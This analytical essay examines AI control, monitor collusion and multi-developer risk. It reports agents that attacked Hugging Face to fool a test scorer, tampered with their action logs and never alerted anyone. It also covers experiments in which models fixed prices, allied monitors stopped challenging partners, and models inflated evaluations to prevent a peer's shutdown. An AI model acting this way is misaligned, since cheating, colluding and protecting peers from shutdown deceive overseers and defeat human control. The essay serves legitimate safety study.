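Drexler expected the conditions that hinder collusion to suit developers for other reasons. But commercial incentives now seem to favour AI systems that work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes products that divide a task among several copies of one model. In Anthropic's own tests, a research tool built this way outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent, and working in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 per cent. Such systems cost more to run and offer large gains only on tasks that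 divide into fairly separate parts.

In early multi-agent systems, people wrote out each agent's role. Epoch AI, a research organisation, expected developers to replace these instructions by training models to divide up work, share what they learn and settle conflicts themselves. It based the forecast partly on the teams that leading developers were hiring.

Training agents to share work gives them practice in predicting one another and communicating efficiently. These skills would also help them collude, although learning to share work doesn't in itself teach agents to deceive their overseers. Joint training also makes several of Drexler's safeguards harder to keep, because teams of similar agents work best when they can communicate freely and remember what the others have done. A developer could limit the danger by training its working agents together and keeping the monitors out of that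 training.

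## What have experiments and incidents shown about AI systems acting together?

AI agents have already worked together on a large scale against their developer's wishes, and investigators found no agent that alerted a person. Most were copies of one model, and they were trying to cheat on a test rather than escape human control. There is far less evidence about models from rival developers.

AI systems can cooperate for several reasons, and a developer would have to respond to each differently. A system may cooperate because it tends to help its peers, or because its developer trained it or told it to. Several systems may also share an aim that their overseers would oppose, such as disabling a monitor. A developer can change the systems' training or instructions to discourage unwanted cooperation, but systems with a shared hostile aim would have a reason to cooperate whatever their instructions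 were.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit flaws in software. Many of the tasks were impossible (roughly 30 to 40 per cent, according to the test's creators), and agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Some found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

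For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records of about 1,300 agents. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a single internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was mostly copies of one model cooperating, with some help from another model by the same developer.

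The agents were trying to pass the test, and they wrongly assumed that OpenAI's automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn enough about the scorer to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. These counts are rough because an AI system did the classification and the investigators had no time to check it carefully.

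#### Why the agents helped one another

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group achieved things its members probably couldn't have achieved alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. Agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results.

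Those sacrifices are hard to reconcile with the repeated-game argument, under which self-interested systems should stop cooperating when they don't expect to meet again. Some of these agents gave up the most to help others just before they shut down. But they may have given up less than it seems, because several thought they had already disqualified themselves, and one reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

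Training may also have made the agents cooperative. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under the direction of other agents, according to Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. If so, cooperation that OpenAI wanted in one setting spread to another where it didn't want it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so they can't say how much of it came from a general inclination to help and how much from a habit of following orders.

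#### Why nobody reported the attack

Many of the agents recognised that they were acting outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, because it considered this manipulative. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack joined in.

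The investigators searched all the records they had for agents that considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, while others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead.

This is evidence against the idea that large conspiracies are fragile because any member can expose them. If each of the 700 attackers had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so was 0.99^700, or about 0.1 per cent. Even if each agent's chance was only one in a thousand, there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one would alert a person. The agents' tendency to report must therefore have been very weak, or their decisions must have been closely correlated. Both are plausible, since nearly all of the agents were copies.

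However, the 700 were not a random sample of OpenAI's agents. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so agents that might have objected may never have known about the attack. The incident also doesn't test the leniency schemes researchers have borrowed from competition law, because nobody had offered these agents a reward for informing on the others.

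#### Cheating or hostility?

The agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. The agents' shared aim therefore went against the rules of the test and was harmful to Hugging Face, but there is little sign that they planned to escape oversight for its own sake. The investigation did not examine whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

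One limitation of the investigation illustrates the problem with using copies as monitors. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had misled them, and they worried that it was too charitable to the agents it was studying.

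The models were "operating under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the incident doesn't show that control fails when a developer applies it in full. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims in a heading that the company's production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe, but the outside investigators did not assess how effective its safeguards were.

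The agents' persistence is more worrying. On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI replaced some of its internal software, which erased an earlier message board, but agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents also passed their efforts on to two later generations, which went undetected for weeks. Drexler's advice to use systems that keep no memory between tasks works only if those systems have nowhere else to leave notes.

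Like OpenAI's agents, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 have coordinated without permission, according to a UK AI Security Institute report cited by Anderson. They coordinated with agents from other test runs during cybersecurity testing. This case seems to have been less serious, but it makes the behaviour harder to blame on one company's training.

### When copies work against each other

Copies of a model do not always take the same side. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language. They started with no information about one another. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

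The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one copy locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although some truces came only after one copy had won by force.

Having the same parameters is therefore not enough to make two systems cooperate. Conflicting instructions can matter more. This gives some support to Drexler's proposal to assign AI systems opposing jobs. But the copies were acting on conflicting goals that Anthropic had given them. If training left every copy with the same hidden aim, conflicting instructions might not stop them from cooperating when that aim was at stake.

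The truces are not entirely reassuring either. In many of them, the copies explained the conflict, cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to intervene, as a developer would want. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest between the programming languages and the losers abandoned their users' instructions, although the decision belonged to the users.

#### Thinking alike without cooperating

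Other experiments in the series show that copies can make very similar choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their first piece of work the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of project, even though they could talk to one another.

This similarity did not always help the agents. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment. In theory, copies that know they will choose alike should cooperate. These copies apparently did not take that into account, so the danger that copies will cooperate merely by recognising their similarity may be more distant than the theory suggests.

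Agents did cooperate when doing so was profitable and easy to recognise. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began fixing prices almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Cutting off private messages is therefore not enough to prevent collusion if agents can see and respond to each other's actions. However, the agents were pursuing the goal they had been given, and their collusion would have harmed customers rather than their own overseers.

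#### How good are agents at teamwork?

A conspiracy also needs some skill, and the results on this were mixed. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice, while facts known only to individual members pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

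Most of these models would therefore be poor at a conspiracy that required them to combine what each had noticed. The best model was much better, so developers should not expect this weakness to last.

Teamwork did not always give agents a clear advantage. In a search for software flaws, 45 cooperating agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the cooperating agents used about four times as much computation and could search more widely. In the parts of the software that both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

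### Offers of a secret alliance

The experiments so far mostly involved copies of one model. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, first released in May 2026) comes closer to testing what rivals' models would do. Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents in two games a secret advantage, either a private channel or a set of private hints, and told them it was unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse the offer. If it accepted, it had to choose a partner, which could also refuse.

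Ten of the twelve models accepted offers to collude at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer when the wording mentioned unfairness, but often accepted when that mention was removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never accepting the private channel to accepting it every time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were similarly sensitive to the wording. A developer that tests a model only with an obviously improper offer could therefore wrongly conclude that the model would refuse to collude.

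One of the games resembles monitoring. Players lay cards face down and say what they are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. After two players formed an alliance with a private channel, the rate at which they challenged claims fell from 97.6 to 30.7 per cent, and their average score roughly tripled. About three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. This is close to the failure that developers fear, in which a monitor sees something suspicious but doesn't report it, in order to help a partner.

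Models from different companies also formed alliances. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its partner for the private hints, and nearly all its alliances went ahead. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, and most of their alliances failed because Claude refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz had small models play the games through, some alliances paired models from different developers, such as a Mistral model and a Meta Llama model.

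So models from rival developers can collude when someone gives them the means and they have a reason to win. But these were games in which the players were told to maximise their scores, and none of them risked anything by betraying an overseer. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise scores, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14 per cent of the time, although it still accepted every offer of a private channel.

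In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested agents that were cooperating instead of competing. They gave two agents on a team a secret channel without asking them to collude. Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to favour their partner over the team. But in the paper's example of a message from such an agent, the agent only says which task it will take and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. The paper also reports that agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that weren't collusive, which it calls "collusion on paper". Monitors that read only agents' messages could therefore raise many alarms about collusion that never happens.

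### Do models favour their own family?

A monitor might be more lenient towards another model because it recognises that the model is related to it. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested for a milder form of this favouritism, which they call welfare regard, where models act as if they care how other models fare. In one of their seven settings, a model could give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another agent could work. In another, it could comfort an agent that had received abusive comments.

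Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard overall, in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 27 to 32 per cent for the others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models of their own family better than other models, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse. Averaged across the settings, this difference in treatment was at most 13 percentage points.

Claude responded mainly to the other agent's label. In one setting, it shared resources 51 per cent of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude, but only 15 per cent of the time with a Claude model labelled as GPT. It rarely gave the other agent's identity as its reason. If monitors behave the same way, a developer could remove much of the bias simply by not telling them which model they are reviewing. That would stop working if models learned to recognise related models by their style, as models in some earlier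 studies already could.

Cassel and colleagues caution that nobody has established a link between this kind of regard and collusion, since comforting an agent is very different from concealing its sabotage. They also can't tell whether the models care about one another or are only copying human manners. When the researchers repeated the test in which a model monitored a conversation between other agents, Claude's preference for its own family did not reappear.

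*Peer Preservation* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eight models tested took steps to protect another model from being shut down, such as giving it a better evaluation than it deserved. A monitor that did this would be colluding in the ordinary sense, even if it acted out of something like kindness and had no wider plan.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Monitors that never cooperate can still fail together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead us to expect. In a simplified form, the measure is

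similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two monitors each judge 90 per cent of cases correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong in 82 per cent of cases. If they actually do so in 91 per cent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and they are both wrong in 5.5 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent.

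Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

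These results suggest that monitors from rival developers share more blind spots than their separate origins would imply, and that the overlap may grow as models improve. But the models in both studies are now old, and they were tested on answering questions, not on spotting sabotage. A developer would need to measure how often its own monitors miss the same harmful acts.

### How far the evidence reaches

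The evidence is strong enough that developers should plan for unwanted cooperation among copies of one model. The Hugging Face agents helped one another even though it left them somewhat worse off, and they didn't need a lasting hostile aim to do so. Anderson concludes from this that if something in a situation leads one copy to misbehave, many others in the same situation may follow, so a model that seems well behaved in most circumstances could still produce a large group of misbehaving agents at once. Anthropic's experiments show that conflicting instructions can divide copies, but developers couldn't rely on that to protect them from an aim all the copies shared.

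The evidence of cooperation is weaker for different models from one developer. GPT-5.6 Sol joined an attack led by another OpenAI model, so such cooperation is possible. But Sol made up only about 5 per cent of the attackers, and both models may have had similar training in teamwork. The favouritism that Cassel and colleagues measured varies between model families and is reversed in Grok. Developers therefore can't assume either that a model will protect others in its family or that it won't.

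There is evidence that models from different developers have formed secret alliances in games and made the same mistakes on tests, but none here that they have joined forces against the people overseeing them. This is only mildly reassuring, because they have had few chances to do so. The agents in the Hugging Face attack all came from OpenAI, and Anthropic ran its experiments on its own models.

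A useful experiment would have one company's model do realistic work that included some sabotage and another company's model review it. The researchers would first check that the reviewer could recognise the sabotage without contact with the other model, then let the two communicate and see whether the reviewer became less likely to report it. Repeating the test with a copy of the first model as the reviewer, and then with a sibling from the same company, would show how much protection another company's model adds. The researchers would also have to vary the instructions to find out why a reviewer keeps quiet, since one that has learned to defer to other agents needs different training from one that is trying to help the sabotage succeed.

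Until someone runs such tests, the best available advice is probably Anderson's recommendation to use a different model as the monitor, preferably one from a different family. He notes that developers usually use a different model but rarely choose one from another family.

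## What is one developer's control worth if others do not adopt it?

Even if a developer's monitors never colluded or failed together, its control would protect the world only from its own systems. That protection is worth a great deal if the developer runs the most dangerous systems or can use them to defend everyone else, but little if several rivals run equally dangerous systems without control.

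### The second system problem

In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight imagines two developers. The first carefully solves the very hard problem of building an AI that would never hurt anyone, and turns it on without incident. The second sees how good it is and carelessly builds another, which kills everyone. If AI is dangerous by default, learning to build a safe system isn't enough. Somebody also has to stop everyone else from ever building an unsafe one, anywhere.

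Dynomight compares this to a thought experiment by Bostrom, in which someone discovers how to make a nuclear weapon out of glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never build one, but a single person who did could still destroy a city. One response would be to spread people out, so that no single weapon could kill many of them. At the average population density of the continental United States, the zone of heavy damage from the country's most powerful warhead would contain about 1,200 people, compared with roughly 800,000 at Manhattan's density. It is harder to see how people could arrange society so that no single AI could do too much damage, because a system much smarter than they are would look for harms the arrangement didn't prevent.

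Dynomight's story is about alignment, but control has the same problem. Control also lasts only as long as whoever runs the model keeps applying it, whereas an aligned model would probably stay aligned if a different company ran it unchanged. Once a model's parameters are public, nobody can ensure that everyone who runs it will apply control.

AI Safety Fundamentals, in an introduction to AI governance, points out that a single developer with good intentions might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer might misjudge the danger, especially if the arguments for it are theoretical and concern something that has never happened. Or it might understand the danger but rush anyway because it thinks its own system would be safer than the one a rival is about to release, and the rival may be thinking the same thing.

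### Adding up the risks

Suppose that developer 1 has a probability p₁ of causing a catastrophe over some period, developer 2 has a probability p₂, and so on. If the risks are independent and any one failure is a catastrophe for everyone, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

All the probabilities in this section are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. If five developers each carry a 10 per cent risk, the total risk is 41 per cent. If one of them adopts control that cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the total is still 35 per cent. Even perfect control at that developer would lower it only to 34 per cent.

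| Developers using control | Total risk | Reduction due to the latest adopter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | – |
| 1 | 35% | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 29% | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 21% | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 14% | 7.9 points |
| 5 | 5% | 8.6 points |

Each adopter cuts its own risk by 9 points, but the last one does more for the world than the first. This is because a developer's control matters only if nobody else causes a catastrophe anyway. If control lowers a developer's risk from p to p′, the total risk falls by

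(p − p′) × the chance that no other developer causes a catastrophe.

That chance is 66 per cent for the first adopter and 96 per cent for the last. If the other developers were together 95 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe, the same control would reduce the total risk by less than half a percentage point. People who expect other developers to cause a catastrophe therefore have the least reason to value one developer's control, at least for its direct effect.

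The arithmetic looks worse when we take Dynomight's word "forever" into account. If each developer's risk is 10 per cent per year and nothing else changes, the average wait for a catastrophe is about 2.4 years without control and 2.9 years if one developer adopts it. One developer's control would therefore delay the catastrophe by about half a year on average.

### When one developer carries most of the risk

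A developer well ahead of the others could account for most of the danger, because the most capable system is probably the one most able to overpower people. The assumption that five developers are equally dangerous may therefore be wrong.

Suppose that the leader's risk is 30 per cent and that four followers have a risk of 3 per cent each. The total is 38 per cent, close to the 41 per cent for five equal developers. If the leader alone adopts control and cuts its risk by nine tenths, to 3 per cent, the total falls to 14 per cent. This is a drop of 24 points, compared with 6 when one of the five equal developers makes the same proportional cut.

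If all four followers adopted equally strong control and the leader did not, the total would still be 31 per cent. Most of the danger would remain even though four out of five companies were using control, so counting companies would overstate the protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) follows similar reasoning. It commits the company to delaying development if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A separate commitment requires Anthropic to keep up with competitors if they all have strong safeguards. In other cases, the policy allows delay but doesn't require it.

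A leading developer's control removes most of the danger only while that developer leads, and followers catch up. AI Safety Fundamentals gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. About a year after OpenAI announced it, researchers at Huawei released a model of comparable size, and within another half a year roughly six developers had done so. If all four followers in the earlier example reached the 30 per cent risk that the leader would pose without control, and none of them used control, the total risk would be 77 per cent, even with the original leader still at 3 per cent.

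### How independent are the risks?

The formula overstates the total risk if developers tend to fail for the same reason. At the extreme, all the risks might depend on one shared unknown, such as how readily AI systems develop hostile aims. If every more dangerous developer fails whenever a safer one does, the total risk equals the risk of the most dangerous developer.

If five developers each had a 10 per cent risk of failure, the total risk would also be 10 per cent. One developer's control would not reduce it, because the other four would all fail in the circumstances where control prevented the first from failing. If the leader's risk were 30 per cent and each follower's were 3 per cent, the total would be 30 per cent, and the leader's control would cut it to 3 per cent.

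Shared causes therefore make the total smaller but widen the difference between a leader and one developer among equals. A leader's control is worth 27 points to the world instead of 24, while control by one developer among equals is worth nothing instead of 6. The truth is probably between full independence and full dependence, because rival developers use similar methods but have different staff, data and precautions.

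The formula also assumes that each developer's risk does not depend on what the others do. Defenders of unilateral control dispute this assumption more than any other.

### Can controlled systems contain uncontrolled ones?

Shlegeris argues that the world is better off if some developers have controlled or aligned their models, even if others run misaligned systems without safeguards. This would help most if the careful developers were the more powerful ones. Their models could defend against attacks by the misaligned systems and compete with them for resources and in research.

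Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, similarly hopes that cautious developers will together be strong enough at any given time to contain incautious ones. They could do this by stopping incautious developers from deploying dangerous systems, or by preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe once they are running. He thinks that if cautious developers gave up building AI, incautious ones would probably have the most powerful systems.

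Some of this protection would come from ordinary commercial work. If AI systems have already found and fixed most of the flaws in widely used software, an uncontrolled system of similar ability will have fewer flaws to exploit. It will also have more trouble earning money or winning allies if it must compete with equally capable systems that people trust more.

If such defences halved the followers' risk, from 3 to 1.5 per cent each, the total in the leader's case would fall from 14 to about 9 per cent. Defence matters much more when the developers are equal. If one of five equal developers controls its own systems, the total falls from 41 to 35 per cent. If it could also halve the risk from the other four, the total would be 19 per cent, so most of the benefit would come from defence. But a developer no stronger than its rivals is less likely than a leader to be able to protect the world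 from all of them.

#### How much strength would the careful developers need?

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, based on a July 2025 interview, Karnofsky argues that partial adoption is still valuable. According to the summary, the side with 90 per cent of the resources has usually won, and several responsible companies could use their AI systems to detect and counter rogue ones.

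The value of one developer's control depends on how many more resources defence needs than attack. If careful developers hold 90 per cent of the resources, they have nine times as much as the rest, so they should win as long as defence needs less than nine times the resources of attack. If they hold only 60 per cent, the limit is one and a half times. Control uses some of their resources, which lowers both limits. If it uses a fifth, the limits fall to 7.2 and 1.2. Careful developers can therefore devote a large share of their resources to control if they hold a large majority, but not if they hold a narrow one.

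Karnofsky may be inclined to favour this argument, because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. He therefore has a large financial stake in a company that says it should stay at the frontier because it is careful. This doesn't show that he is wrong, and he is frank about the danger. He puts the chance of things going well at roughly 50 per cent if people remain as reckless as they are now. If that estimate is right, the other developers must have at least about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Assuming the risks are independent, one developer's control then has at least about half the direct benefit it would have if the others were certain to avoid one.

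#### What a controlled defender could do

A controlled system might itself be misaligned, which makes it a questionable defense against other AI systems. It could deliberately leave a flaw unfixed or help the system it was supposed to stop. People would have to keep checking its work while relying on that work for protection.

Some defensive work suits this arrangement well. A controlled system can search for software flaws and propose repairs, which people or a trusted model can test before anyone installs them. OpenAI used agents in much this way to test its containment during the September 2026 pause. Responding to an attack in progress is harder, because a system that waits for approval may act too late, while acting without approval requires the kind of freedom that control is meant to restrict.

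### Would a restricted guardian lose?

Dynomight argues that the usual ways of making a "guardian" AI safe would stop it from protecting people from unsafe AIs. If developers limit its abilities, an unlimited rival will outsmart it. If it only follows orders or answers questions, it will lose to a rival that acts on its own initiative. And if developers restrict its access to the world, it can't stop the rival from stealing nuclear launch codes. This last restriction is containment, so the objection applies directly to control.

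Dynomight sees three ways out, all of them uncomfortable:

1. The guardian stops anyone else from building a new AI, by whatever means necessary.
2. The guardian has such a lead, because it came first, that no other system ever catches up.
3. The most effective safe system turns out to be just as capable as the most effective system of any kind.

The first would be strange to ask of a controlled system, since it would give power over everyone to an AI whose developer doubts its aims. The third is unlikely to be strictly true of control, because containment handicaps the system. That leaves the second, which is roughly the question of whether the leader can accept that handicap and stay ahead.

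Byrnes (2022) is also pessimistic. He argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AI systems would often fail to protect the world from bad ones, partly because attack may be easier than defence and partly because people wouldn't trust the good systems enough. Lack of trust is an especially awkward problem for control, because developers use control on systems they don't trust. One of the few remedies Byrnes thinks might work is a friendly AI that people could no longer correct, which is close to the opposite of control.

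However, Dynomight imagines a duel between one guardian and one rival, and a controlled system wouldn't have to fight alone. The careful developers could run far more copies on far more computers, with help from governments. Restrictions also limit some tasks more than others. A system kept off the internet can't chase a rival across networks, but it can find flaws in code that people bring to it almost as well as before. By finding such flaws months earlier, a guardian that would lose the duel might still have made the rival's attack much harder.

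#### The law as a handicap

Defenders face legal and political limits unrelated to safety. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) point out that a defensive AI and its owners have to obey the law, while a hostile system can break into computers, steal money and use it to hire people. A private security company may have little authority outside its clients' own machines. Police can usually act only after someone breaks a law, and only within their own territory. An army can act abroad but may start a war by doing so.

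This is particularly awkward when the owner of the dangerous system doesn't think it is dangerous. A developer whose AI has escaped would presumably welcome help, but one that sees nothing wrong with its AI would refuse it. Other companies would then have no right to interfere until the system did something illegal, by which time it might be too late. Defenders have some legal advantages, including public credibility, lawful access to money and the cooperation of the authorities. Otto.barten and Martin don't claim to know which side has the overall advantage.

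#### Layers and domains

They worry more about attackers having several ways to win. Suppose a system could take over by winning in any one of three domains, such as computer networks, biology or physical infrastructure, and defenders have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding each. Their chance of holding all three is only 73 per cent.

Defenders can improve those odds by adding layers within each domain, but as with monitors, this works well only if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers in every domain, each stopping 90 per cent of attacks, would raise the chance of holding all three domains to 99.7 per cent. But if one domain were neglected and stayed at its original 90 per cent, the chance of holding all three could not exceed 90 per cent, however good the other defences were.

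#### Who pays for the defence?

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, gives a reason why the result may depend on who bears the cost of defense. It describes a simple contest in which the chance that a system keeps working depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs to make only enough effort to deter it from trying again. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps attacking, and the defender has to make its greatest possible effort.

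Suppose that a unit of effort costs each side 1, and that a hostile AI values a takeover at 50. Society values preventing it at 100, so its ratio of cost to value is 0.01, lower than the attacker's 0.02, and the attacker gives up. But a company that counts only a tenth of society's loss as its own values prevention at 10. Its ratio is 0.1, higher than the attacker's, so the attack goes ahead. Defence by controlled AI may therefore work if governments pay for it but fail if developers have to.

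### What if control costs the leader its lead?

If the leader adopts control, the total risk falls from 38 to 14 per cent, or to about 9 per cent with some help from defence. But if control slows the leader so much that a non-adopter overtakes it, the former leader's risk is 3 per cent and the new leader's is 30 per cent. The total is then 38 per cent, the same as if the former leader had not adopted control.

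It might even be worse off if the new leader were more careless in other ways. Such a company could have a risk of 40 per cent, which would raise the total to 47 per cent. Even without counting any benefit from defence, control by the original leader would still be worthwhile on average if the chance of losing the lead to such a company were below about 73 per cent.

Whether a developer keeps its lead depends on how long the lead is and how much speed it gives up. If a rival keeps up its own pace and gains nothing from the leader's discoveries, the time it takes to catch up is

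lead ÷ share of speed given up.

A developer with a three-month lead stays ahead for five years if control slows it by 5 per cent, for 15 months if control slows it by 20 per cent, and for only three months if it pauses completely. It can therefore make sense for a developer to adopt safeguards that slow it only slightly, even if no one else does, while refusing to pause unless others do too.

Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains why he pushed Anthropic to drop what many people had taken as a promise to pause unilaterally. He argues that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a careful developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He wants safeguards that reduce risk the most while doing the least damage to the business. But he doesn't rule out a pause by one company, which he thinks could sometimes be the best way to warn others.

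In the interview he went further and said the race is not mainly a failure to coordinate. He expected that if everyone who shared his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of people who don't believe in the danger, or don't mind it, would take over the money and much of the talent. If he is right, the main effect of a careful leader stepping aside is that another developer takes the lead.

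This argument's weakness is that almost any developer can use it. A company that wants to keep going has an incentive to believe its rivals are worse, and it is poorly placed to judge. In the example, losing the lead increases the risk only if the new leader is more dangerous than the old one was without control. If the two are equally dangerous, control can at worst waste the premium. So a developer that rejects a safeguard for fear of falling behind needs evidence both that the safeguard would make it lose the lead and that its likely successor would be more dangerous.

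A leader can also lose its advantage without slowing down, if someone steals its model. The thief could run the model without control, adding 30 per cent of risk while the original developer's risk stayed at 3 per cent. The total would be 40 per cent, slightly higher than if nobody had used control, because the thief would be a sixth source of danger. How much a leader's control is worth therefore depends partly on its security. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic could protect its models from state-backed thieves within the next couple of years unless it paused development or slowed it about as much.

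### Weakest links and best shots

How much one developer's control is worth depends first on whether a single failure is fatal. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) drew a useful distinction between kinds of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer described two other possibilities, weakest-link goods, whose amount depends on the smallest contribution, and best-shot goods, whose amount depends on the largest.

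Varian illustrates the difference with a city under attack. If one wall surrounds the city and each family builds a stretch of it, the enemy comes over at the lowest point, so a family gains no protection by building higher than its neighbours. If there are several walls, one inside another, only the highest matters, and one family can protect everybody by building a high wall.

| Situation | Closest kind of good | What one developer's control is worth |
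|---|---|---|
| One failure is fatal, and developers fail for a shared reason | Weakest link | Nothing, unless the adopter was the most dangerous developer |
| One failure is fatal, and developers fail independently | Sum of contributions | The risk it removes from its own systems, which is large mainly for a leader |
| A strong defender can contain other developers' failures | Best shot | The risk it removes from its own systems, plus protection from the others while it stays strong enough |

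Anthropic describes something like the weakest-link case when it warns that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In Varian's version, the person with the least to gain relative to the burden of the effort determines how safe everyone is. Safety tends to fall as more people join, because one of them is likely to find the effort especially burdensome. Each person's best response is to match the others up to a limit. Anthropic's policy contains a commitment of this kind. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably powerful model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own development if necessary.

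People are less tempted to free-ride on a weakest-link good, because nobody else can make up for what they fail to do. Hirshleifer concluded that shortages tend to be less severe for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, and more severe for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, report that experiments strongly confirmed this. But a developer has a reason to match its rivals' control measures only if it cares about the catastrophe. One that doesn't believe in the danger will do little to control its AI, whatever the others do.

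The best-shot case is much better for a careful leader, because the leader can protect people even from developers that will never adopt control. But if three careful companies could each defend the world, each may wait for the other two to do it. The one that acts pays for the defence while its rivals spend their money on getting ahead. The premium therefore matters even where defence beats attack, since a leader that pays too much may no longer be the strongest defender.

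Which case applies will probably change as AI improves. While uncontrolled systems are only about as capable as people, a strong defender has a reasonable chance of containing one that gets loose. Seth Herd, replying to otto.barten and Martin, thinks this defence wouldn't work against a superintelligence that could invent and plan at a superhuman level, so it would only give people months or years of extra safety. If he is right, one developer's control is worth most in the early years, and after that its value depends on whether the other developers have adopted control or had to stop.

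## Can control reach models whose weights are public?

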